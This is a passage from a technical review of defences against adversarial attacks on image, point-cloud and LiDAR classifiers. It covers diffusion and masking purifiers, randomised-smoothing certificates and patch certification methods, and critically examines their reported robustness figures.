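Divide-and-Conquer was about 12 points more robust than DiffPure at its best setting, and slightly more accurate on clean images. The stated budget of 8/255 may be a mistake, because the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison scored 39.11%, about what such classifiers usually score at 4/255. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, later ran the released code on 256 clean ImageNet pictures and measured 69.53% accuracy, five points lower than the published figure but within the margin of error.

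On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, Divide-and-Conquer reached 93.16% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 80.45% under AutoAttack but only 59.38% under 200 steps of PGD. The adversarially trained classifiers in the comparison scored between 64.95% and 66.01% under PGD and between 61.04% and 63.38% under AutoAttack, so even their lower scores were above Divide-and-Conquer's 59.38%.

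The size of the lead over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is unclear. Pei and colleagues list DiffPure at 56.84% under PGD, which would make the lead 2.5 points. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, exactly ten points less. Both papers give the same AutoAttack score for DiffPure, so one of the PGD figures may be a copying error.

The mask may not explain the whole lead, because the two purifiers differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues describe the original Divide-and-Conquer as averaging over 20 purified copies, while DiffPure normally classifies one. When Du and colleagues averaged over 50 copies with DiffPure, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also about 93%, so averaging could explain the three-point gain in clean accuracy. Pei and colleagues tested different thresholds, noise levels and combinations of network blocks, but every version used an attention mask. Leaving out any one block changed robust accuracy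 by less than two points.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Divide-and-Conquer was 12.85 points more robust than Lee and Kim's purifier but 5.51 points less accurate on clean images. Some of the extra robustness may come from using more noise.

### Rebuilding tiles from their surroundings

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, proposed an earlier method that needs no attention map. It divides the image into 16 × 16 pixel tiles and randomly sorts them into groups. A network then hides one group at a time and rebuilds it from the others. Joining the rebuilt groups gives a complete image in which no tile is a direct copy of the input.

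They justified this with a linear classifier. If a purifier leaves a share s of the perturbation, the classifier's total shifts on average by s × ε × m × n. Removing the perturbation from half the tiles therefore reduces the average shift as much as halving it in all of them. However, the tiles used for rebuilding are still perturbed, and similar-looking tiles may carry similar perturbations. During training, Liu, Lian and colleagues mixed parts of the input back into the rebuilt picture so that the network would learn to compensate for leftover perturbations.

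The tests used ImageNet pictures that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly, and nine attacks at the large budget of 16/255. For Inception-v3, the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 0.04% to 75.00%. The defended system's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 58.52%, and its accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 87.30%. The attacks targeted only the classifier, and the network had trained on examples of all nine, so the results do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar attack or one designed to defeat it.

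### Making the picture more predictable

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also hides tiles and predicts them, but it uses the prediction error to determine how to adjust the input rather than pasting the predictions into the picture.

The simpler version uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to predict hidden tiles from visible ones. For each hidden tile, it computes attention weights that set how much each visible tile contributes to the prediction. In one example, the hidden tile showed a hole in a piece of tape, and the network relied mainly on the surrounding tiles and on another, similar hole. After a barely visible attack, it gave high weights to distant tiles with different colours and shapes. In a test on 150 images, even very small perturbations changed the weights sharply, and the prediction error rose too.

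Ideally, the purifier would restore the weights of the clean image, but it does not have that image. Dou and colleagues therefore reduce the prediction error L_rec, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual hidden tiles. Each step changes the picture by

x ← clip(x − λ · sign(∇ₓL_rec(x))),

where λ is the step size and "clip" limits the total change. This is PGD run in the opposite direction, to lower an error instead of raising it.

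Dou and colleagues give a theorem linking a larger change in the attention weights to a larger prediction error. The proof expands a squared sum and drops the cross terms, which is not valid in general, so their measurements are better support for the link. Even if the link holds, a low prediction error does not prove that a picture is clean, because a plain grey image would be perfectly predictable. The limit on total change prevents anything so extreme, but the purifier could still remove unusual details that belong in the picture.

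The best evidence for AMRM-Pure is a comparison with ordinary noising and denoising that uses the same generative model for both. Dou and colleagues ran both methods with MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on images with some tiles hidden, and attacked each with 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws at 8/255.

| Dataset | Noising and denoising: clean | Noising and denoising: robust | AMRM-Pure: clean | AMRM-Pure: robust |
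|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.13% | 42.99% | 92.03% | 50.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.29% | 13.57% | 70.03% | 24.39% |
| SVHN | 92.28% | 40.07% | 94.91% | 46.57% |

AMRM-Pure did better in every column, so it gained robustness without losing clean accuracy. Results on ImageNet were less impressive. At 4/255, the MaskDiT version had a robust accuracy of 32.29%, compared with 30.15% for DiffPure, but its clean accuracy was two points lower. The version with the simpler masked autoencoder had a robust accuracy of only 24.75%.

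These robust accuracies may be too high because of the sign function in the purifier's update. Like rounding, it has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so an attack that computes exact gradients gets no information about how the purifier's adjustments respond to the input. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the sign function would be a stronger test.

Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned the MaskDiT version on attacked images, using the classifier's loss. With 25 denoising steps, it reached 62.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 63.35% they list for an adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack. But the result depended strongly on the number of steps, with scores of 49.22% at 15 steps, 51.34% at 20 and 58.22% at 30. With 15 or 20 steps, it was about as robust as the version without fine-tuning. The highest score can't be treated as typical until the 11-point jump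 between 20 and 25 steps is explained.

### Choosing regions by occlusion or by object

Strong activations do not always show which parts of an image determine a network's decision. *MSID*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Popovici, 2025), tests this more directly. It groups similar neighbouring pixels at several scales, then covers parts of the image to find which regions most affect the classifier's output. A diffusion model inpaints those regions, and a final stage removes visible artefacts. Popovici reports improvements over existing purifiers of up to 5.42% on CIFAR-10 and 10.75% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is a poor test of randomised purifiers.

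*Conditioned Denoising Helps Defend Against Adversarial Attacks*, an undated student project by Zhou and Loza, used object detectors to make masks and Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to inpaint the masked regions. On up to 1,000 COCO pictures, precision was 0.80 on clean images, 0.50 after attacks and 0.72 after purification. Zhou and Loza credit masking with an 18% improvement but call the method only "modestly effective". They also describe the masks as identifying attacked regions, although the detectors find objects and the attacks could change pixels anywhere.

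### Can the mask be trusted?

Divide-and-Conquer computes its mask from the attacked image, using the same classifier the attacker wants to fool. An attacker who knows this can search for a perturbation that also moves the mask, so that important pixels receive only weak noise. The threshold blocks ordinary gradients, but the attacker can use BPDA to replace it with a smooth curve when computing them.

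Pei and colleagues' ImageNet results give a rough idea of how much an attacker could gain. If a perturbation emptied the mask, every pixel would receive noise at level 0.2, where DiffPure's robust accuracy was 40.63%. If it extended the mask over the whole image, the level would be 0.4, where DiffPure scored 41.67%. Either way, Divide-and-Conquer's 60.06% could fall by nearly 20 points, although averaging over several copies might preserve some of the difference. Dou and colleagues measured attention shifts which suggest that small perturbations can move such maps, but they studied a masked autoencoder, not a classifier's activations.

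Even a correct mask puts the strongest noise on the most useful part of the picture. In the earlier linear example, the picture of the cat contributed +0.60 to the total and the perturbation −0.96. If the masked region holds 80% of both, erasing it leaves +0.12 and −0.19, so the output is still "dog". Removing the same proportion of the evidence for the cat and of the perturbation cannot change the answer. The purifier has to restore some of the evidence without the perturbation. If it recovers half of the evidence it erased, the total becomes +0.17 and the output "cat". On a clean picture, the same purifier would lower the total from +0.60 to +0.36, leaving less room for other errors. Pei and colleagues saw this loss in practice, as clean accuracy rose steadily when they raised the threshold and so made the mask smaller.

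Lin and colleagues removed the mask from a faster version of Divide-and-Conquer that protected a model choosing products on web pages. Neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy against attackers unaware of the purifier changed by more than the margin of error. Clean accuracy was 90.00% with the mask and 90.25% without it, and robust accuracy was 87.5% with the mask and 84.2% without it. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and did not improve robustness.

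## Can a defence of this kind be proved to work?

Researchers can prove that some of these defences work, but only for one image at a time and only against attacks within a stated limit. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers every attack within that limit, including those not yet invented. Testing against known attacks can't establish this, because a better attack may lower the defence's measured robustness, as happened with DiffPure.

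Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the defended model provably labels correctly under any permitted attack. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that it is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image mentioned earlier, can give certificates against small perturbations. The smoothed classifier is

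g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P[f(x + z) = c],

where f is the original classifier and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the label, where

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Here p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is the probability of the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. If the defender knows only that p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

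Suppose σ is 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and f outputs "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies. The radius is then 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the images that f labels "cat" from all others, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards it. Because 99% of the cloud starts on the cat side, the boundary is 2.33σ from the cloud's centre. A push of 0.5 leaves 63% of the copies on the cat side, and "cat" loses its majority only when the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues proved that this guarantee is tight, so the same probabilities cannot guarantee a larger radius.

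Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates a lower bound from random samples. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. If the labels still all match, the radius rises to 0.80 with 10,000 copies and 0.95 with 100,000. The estimate has a small chance of being wrong, so *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the method as a probabilistic form of certification.

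### A diffusion model in front of the classifier

Smoothing works only if the classifier can recognise noisy images, which usually requires special training. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) avoided retraining the classifier by putting a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as f. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model.

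Their only technical adjustment was to match the two noise scales. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, while the diffusion model expects an image with weight √α and noise with variance 1 − α. The two agree when

σ² = (1 − α) / α,

with σ on the scale from −1 to 1. A σ of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.5, which gives α = 0.8. Under the noise schedule described earlier, this corresponds to t* = 0.145, almost the same as DiffPure's setting for ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues then ran the diffusion model once on each noisy copy and classified the result.

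The theorem also allows several denoising steps, so a defender could get a certificate by running DiffPure thousands of times on an image and counting the labels. But Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after one step than after the full random denoising, which tended to invent details. A sampler that adds no new noise did better still. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it runs the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

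The table gives their certified results on ImageNet, where they used a large classifier called BEiT, along with the best earlier result they list for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 77.1% | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 60.0% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 60.0% | 13.1% | 23.4% |

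Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but their table supports this only up to 1. Larger radii need more noise, and the researchers suspect that the diffusion model then fills in content from the wrong class.

Some of the improvement also comes from the better classifier, BEiT, which has an ordinary accuracy of 88.6% and was trained on additional data. On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet-28-10 trained only on that dataset, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 55.7%, below the 60.4% of the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised certified accuracy to 63.8%. Denoised images differ slightly from the classifier's original training images, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also aims to reduce this mismatch.

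The diffusion model itself improves the classifier's score because it trains on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. At σ = 0.5, a classifier scored 60.1% on images from the specialised denoiser and 72.3% on images from the general one.

For comparison, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under an actual attack with the same ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The true robust accuracy of such purifiers may lie between the certified and measured figures, although the two tests used different noise levels and denoising methods. The certified system also loses more clean accuracy, reaching 85.9% with the fine-tuned WideResNet, compared with about 93% for DiffPure with 50 purifications per image.

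Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and 100,000 of each CIFAR-10 picture. Their system processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so one certificate took about two minutes. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 test images would take two weeks. A user who wants only a label can use far fewer copies, but gets no useful certificate.

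The certified radii are small compared with the budgets in most attack tests. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a uniform brightness change of a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 allows a length of up to 1.74, and Carlini and colleagues give no certified results beyond a radius of 1.0.

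### Two rounds of masks

Patches have no norm budget, so a defence against them needs a different kind of proof. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) places masks at fixed positions so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is, without trying to locate it.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions per side, the distance s between neighbouring positions and the mask width m are

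s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions, s is 33 and m is 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 in each direction, which makes 36 masks in total. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, just inside the first mask. If it starts at pixel 33, it fits inside the next one. With narrower masks at the same positions, an attacker could place the patch so that part of it always remained visible. The proof would then fail, because the visible part may be enough to fool the classifier.

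One mask is therefore certain to remove the patch, but the defender doesn't know which one. The attacker may control the label under all the other masks, so a simple vote could return the wrong answer. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masks instead:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
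3. If no label passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

To certify a clean test image, the defender classifies it under all 666 pairs of masks, 630 with two different masks and 36 with the same mask twice. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no 32-pixel patch can make PatchCleanser return a wrong one.

The proof rules out a wrong label at each step. In step 1, the mask over the patch leaves the same picture as it would on the clean image, so at least one label is correct and a wrong label can't be unanimous. In step 2, a wrong label means that the patch is still at least partly visible. One of the added masks covers the patch, and the classifier labels the resulting picture correctly, so the wrong label fails the test. Step 3 could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common. But then the correct label from the mask over the patch would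 already have passed the test in step 2, because no added mask can change it.

This argument holds for any classifier, however the attacker designs the patch. It requires the correct label, so it applies only to labelled test images. Certified accuracy estimates how often the defence will hold in use, but a user cannot tell from it which new images are safe.

On ImageNet, with a Vision Transformer (ViT) classifier and a patch covering 2% of the image, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy. The classifier alone had 84.8% clean accuracy, and the best earlier certified accuracy was 26.0%. Classification with 36 masks took 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer and therefore larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to classifiers that give an image several labels.

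### Training a classifier to read masked traffic signs

A certificate requires the classifier to recognise an image under every pair of masks, which is difficult when a small detail determines the label. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 96.1% but certified accuracy was only 4.8%. Masks near the centre often hid the digits or the pictogram. For a smaller network, each of the four central masks alone raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

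Saxena and colleagues left the defence unchanged and retrained the classifier on images hidden by random pairs of the defence's own masks:

min over θ of the average of L(f_θ(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y),

where mᵢ and mⱼ are masks with 0 in the hidden area and 1 elsewhere. At least half of the time, one mask came from the 16 central positions. This training raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% and lowered its clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%.

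The defence was also more useful against actual patches with the retrained network. On images with patches designed to fool the undefended classifier, PatchCleanser lowered the normally trained network's accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% but raised the retrained network's accuracy from 80.7% to 85.7%.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement over the original PatchCleanser, whose classifiers were fine-tuned on images with random squares cut out. The normally trained network used here was not trained on masked signs. Saxena and colleagues also trained each network only once and tested digital patches on 2,000 images. Retraining can help only when the visible part of the image still identifies the sign. If two masks hide everything that distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign, no classifier can be certified for both.

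### A single round of masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second round with extra masks in the first, so that at least k masks cover any patch. The main tests use k = 6. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, it returns that one, assuming it comes from the masks over the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label. With a ViT classifier and a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy, which would put CertMask 13.4 points ahead of PatchCleanser.

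However, CertMask's theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the voting rule returns the correct label. At this setting, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose that six of them cover the patch, and that the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every mask. If the patch makes the classifier output the same wrong label under all but one of the other 1,170 masks, the correct label occurs seven times instead of six, and CertMask returns the wrong label. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% therefore should not count as certified accuracy in PatchCleanser's sense.

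CertMask isn't necessarily faster than PatchCleanser either, because it uses many more masks. It needs 1,176 classifications, while PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs at most 666, and only 36 when the labels agree. Lyu and colleagues emphasise that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number.

### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

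A deployed system can't tell whether an incoming image is clean, but it could check whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that if an attack succeeds on an image that was certified when clean, the attacked image fails this check. The unmasked image gets the wrong label and the mask over the patch restores the correct one, so the labels disagree.

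MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks:

1. If no pair of masks changes the classifier's label, return that label. Issue a certificate if no set of three masks changes it either.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask after which no two further masks change the label. Return that label, and issue a certificate if some mask gives a label that no three further masks change.
3. If no single mask passes, try the same approach with two masks in place. If that also fails, return the original label. Neither result receives a certificate.

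The additional masks account for a second patch. MRCert's certificate guarantees the same answer for every image that differs from the received one by a single patch. If the received image has one patch, the clean original is among those images, so the patch cannot have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong if the defended classifier mislabels the clean original.

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a more efficient version of PatchCleanser that can mask a network's intermediate features instead of pixels. They also included VOT, which uses a form of smoothing and can certify patched images. The last column gives the share of clean ImageNet pictures for which the defence would return the correct label with a certificate after any single patch attack.

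| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certificate survives an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

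MRCert's clean accuracy is nearly as high as PatchCURE's, but it certifies fewer clean images because the label has to stay the same under more masks. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched pictures that the undefended classifier got wrong, while PatchCURE did so for none. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

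### Attacks outside the limit

PatchCleanser's proof no longer applies if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. With masks designed for 32-pixel patches, a 40-pixel patch can remain partly visible under every mask. Overestimating the size is safer. Xiang and colleagues found that assuming up to four times the true area hardly affected clean accuracy, although certified accuracy gradually fell. Defending against much larger patches lowers certified accuracy further, to 46.1% for 64-pixel patches and 20.5% for 112-pixel ones.

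The attacker might also use a long, thin patch. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's area, Xiang and colleagues needed masks for six shapes. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square patch. For two patches of 1% each, the defender must test combinations of up to four masks. Certified accuracy in that case was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

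Certificates for small perturbations and for patches do not substitute for each other. Turning a black 32-by-32-pixel square white changes the image by an L2 distance of about 55, far more than any radius Carlini and colleagues certified. A faint perturbation over the whole image extends beyond any mask, so a patch certificate does not cover it. Even a system with both certificates would have no guarantee against a sticker combined with a slight change in lighting, because that attack violates the assumptions of both proofs.

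## Does purification work on LiDAR, radar and satellite data?

Diffusion purification should work on any data that someone can train a diffusion model on, but most of the evidence comes from ordinary photographs. Researchers have also tested purifiers on 3D point clouds, overhead images and some radar data. They usually report large gains, though most of these tests used attacks that weren't designed to get past the purifier.

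LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives a point in three dimensions, and the points together form a point cloud. An attacker can move points, add false ones or delete real ones. Radar uses reflected radio waves and can map velocity as well as range. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into an image whose pixels are complex numbers that record echo strength and phase. An attacker can place reflectors in the scene or transmit false echoes. Cameras on satellites and aircraft photograph the ground, often in near-infrared as well as visible light.

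A digital attack edits the data after the sensor records it. Physical attacks, which here include sending signals into the sensor, usually give the attacker less precise control.

### Adding noise to coordinates

*PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) adapted DiffPure to point clouds. Noise in a point cloud moves the points themselves, instead of changing the brightness of pixels as it does in an image. Suppose α is 0.99 and a point on a chair has the coordinates (0.80, −0.20, 0.10). The forward stage multiplies each coordinate by 0.995 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the random draws are 0.5, −1.0 and 0.3 standard deviations, the point moves to about (0.85, −0.30, 0.13). Every point moves in its own direction, which blurs the chair's surface. The denoiser then moves the points back, step by step, towards a plausible surface.

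Point clouds have no texture to guide the denoiser, so PointDP uses a second network, an encoder, to summarise the shape of the whole input as a list of numbers. The encoder computes this summary from the attacked cloud, so an attacker could try to change it and make the denoiser restore the wrong shape. Sun and colleagues tested PointDP against attacks of this kind.

The PointDP experiments used ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 computer-designed objects in 40 categories, and represented each object by 1,024 points in a cube with edges of length 2. The ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 let the attacker move each coordinate by up to 2.5% of the cube's edge, or about 11 centimetres if the cube were scaled to the length of a 4.5-metre car. PointDP ran the forward process for 10 of its 200 steps.

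Sun and colleagues tested the purifier PointDP on six classifiers against sixteen attacks, and reported an average robust accuracy of 75.9%. Purification lowered average clean accuracy from 92.5% to 87.5%. When the attacker moved points, accuracy was mostly 0% without a defence, but with PointDP it averaged 78.5% under ℓ∞ PGD. When the attacker added points, PointDP raised average accuracy from 29.3% to 84.9%. The gain was smaller when the attacker deleted points, from 60.7% to 75.1%, probably because the purifier can rearrange the remaining points but has no information about the missing ones.

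These attacks targeted the classifier alone. Sun and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack on 128 objects, computing gradients with the adjoint method, as Nie and colleagues had. They label the attack BPDA, but their formula is for the adjoint method. Average accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget fell by only 1.4 points, to 77.1%. On images, evaluations using this method had greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness.

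The adaptive attack on PointDP also seems too weak. The PointNet classifier was 77.1% accurate under this attack but 69.7% accurate under AdvPC, which doesn't take the purifier into account. An attacker who knows the purifier should do better than one who doesn't, though the gap is about as large as the margin of error for 128 objects. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP relies on gradient obfuscation and that a stronger attack might break it. They argue that sufficiently sophisticated obfuscation can still protect a model, but the later results for DiffPure make that a risky assumption.

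Adversarial training is not a reliable alternative for point clouds either. Some classifiers repeatedly select each point's nearest neighbours, which blocks much of the gradient. One adversarially trained classifier, DGCNN, scored 67.4% under PGD, a gradient-based attack, but only 5.4% under a black-box attack that needs no gradient from the model. PointNet, which doesn't select neighbours this way, scored 52.1% and 55.1% under the same two attacks.

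### Purifying inside the classifier

A perturbation that survives purification may have a larger effect in later layers of the classifier. Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024), in *PCLD*, therefore purified both the input and the classifier's internal features after several layers. They left the classifier's weights unchanged but trained a separate diffusion model for each set of features, so a defender needs access to the classifier's internal features and has to train new diffusion models for each classifier.

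The table averages the results of five classifiers on ModelNet40. IF-Defense is an older purifier that deletes outlying points and reconstructs the object's surface. The C&W attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and the kNN attack also keeps neighbouring points close together.

| Attack | No defence | IF-Defense | PointDP | PCLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
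| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.4% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 72.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 4.5% | 81.1% | 64.1% | 71.0% |
| C&W | 0.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| kNN | 0.6% | 85.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Points added | 63.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Points deleted | 70.6% | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.9% |

PCLD had a higher average than PointDP against all six attacks, but IF-Defense did better than PCLD against three of them. IF-Defense therefore also did better than PointDP against those three, which conflicts with Sun and colleagues' tests, where PointDP was 12.6 points more robust than IF-Defense on average. The results differ most for PointNet under ℓ2 PGD, where Sun and colleagues measured 80.1% for PointDP and Gülşen and colleagues measured 33.67%. Different attack settings may explain some of this gap.

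Gülşen and colleagues also chose the number of noise steps separately for each combination of classifier and attack. With the CurveNet classifier, PointDP used 95 steps against ℓ∞ PGD and none against deleted points. With no steps, the purifier does nothing, so its accuracy against deleted points was the same as without a defence. A real defender would not know which attack to expect, so the scores for both diffusion purifiers are optimistic. None of the attacks was designed with the purifier in mind.

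Neither paper on point clouds gives a running time, but PCLD can be much slower than PointDP because it can take many more denoising steps. Against ℓ∞ PGD on the PCT classifier, PointDP took 10 steps and reached 55.55% accuracy, while PCLD took 225 steps across the input and four layers and reached 69.33%.

### Full driving scenes

ModelNet40 objects are complete, centred and evenly sampled, but a car's LiDAR records only the near side of each object and may get just a few points from distant ones. According to *Mirage* (2026), which presents an attack on LiDAR object detectors, researchers designed point-cloud purifiers for single objects with a few thousand points, whereas a driving scene has around 100,000. *Mirage* also warns that deleting outliers can remove the few points from a distant pedestrian or cyclist, so this defence could cause the detector to miss them.

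Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) tested a purifier on full driving scenes in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*. They protected a network that labels every part of the scene, for example as "car" or "person". Like many such networks, it processes a range image instead of the 3D points themselves. Each row of the image represents one of the LiDAR's laser channels, each column represents a horizontal direction, and each pixel value is the distance to the nearest surface.

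Their purifier, DU-AP, does not use a diffusion model. For an attacked range image Yₙ, it looks for an image Y that makes the following sum small:

½‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λR(Y) + μ‖∇ₕY‖².

The first term keeps Y close to the input, the second uses a small network to favour realistic range images, and the third discourages sudden differences between horizontally neighbouring pixels. DU-AP runs five rounds, each of which adjusts Y using the first and third terms and then denoises it with the small network. The rounds are trained together as a single network, a technique called deep unrolling.

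The table gives the intersection over union (IoU) of predicted and correct labels, averaged over all classes, under the strongest attack on each dataset. ATOP is a purifier based on a generative adversarial network.

| Data | No attack | Attack, no defence | Adversarial retraining | ATOP | DU-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI (city streets) | 0.647 | 0.417 | 0.531 | 0.561 | 0.575 |
| SemanticPOSS (university campus) | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.451 |
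| Demonstration vehicle | 1 by definition | 0.325 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.401 |

Gkillas and colleagues' figures show that DU-AP recovered 69% to 74% of the lost IoU on SemanticKITTI and 57% to 59% on SemanticPOSS. The SemanticPOSS results fall short of their claim that it always recovered more than 60% on the public datasets. These figures are averages, and recovery varied by class. Under a medium-strength attack on SemanticPOSS, the IoU for people fell from 0.765 to 0.671, and DU-AP raised it to 0.743. For cars it fell from 0.787 to 0.417, and DU-AP raised it only to 0.547, while adversarial retraining reached 0.671.

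Gkillas and colleagues recorded a 20-minute city drive from a vehicle but had no correct labels for it, so they measured agreement with the network's own predictions on clean data. The score without an attack is therefore 1 by definition. DU-AP recovered only 11% to 18% of the agreement lost to the attacks, which makes the vehicle results less encouraging than they first appear.

DU-AP's main attraction is its small size. Its developers report about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for the segmentation network and 5 million for ATOP. They ran it on a Jetson Orin, a computer designed for use in vehicles, and describe it as suitable for real-time use, but give no time per scan. Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to speed, because a small network can still be slow if it processes every pixel repeatedly. A LiDAR that completes ten sweeps per second leaves at most 0.1 seconds to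 process each one.

The attacks on DU-AP targeted the segmentation network without accounting for the purifier. Gkillas and colleagues also reported a score on clean scans only for the undefended network, so we don't know how much purification lowers that score.

### Objects and signals that fool the sensor

None of these LiDAR tests injected a signal into a real sensor. Even on the demonstration vehicle, the attack edited the range images. An attacker on the road can't adjust every distance in a scan but may be able to add a group of convincing false points by firing laser pulses at the sensor.

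*Navigating Threats*, a 2024 survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes a "frustum attack" that works even when the car compares its LiDAR with a camera. A frustum is the wedge of space behind one part of a camera image. The attacker places false points inside the wedge that contains a real car, so the points match the image even if they are at the wrong distance. The survey reports that the attack got past existing defences against false LiDAR points. Other attackers have used a 3D-printed object to fool a camera and a LiDAR together, and in one study a single object fooled both of these and a radar.

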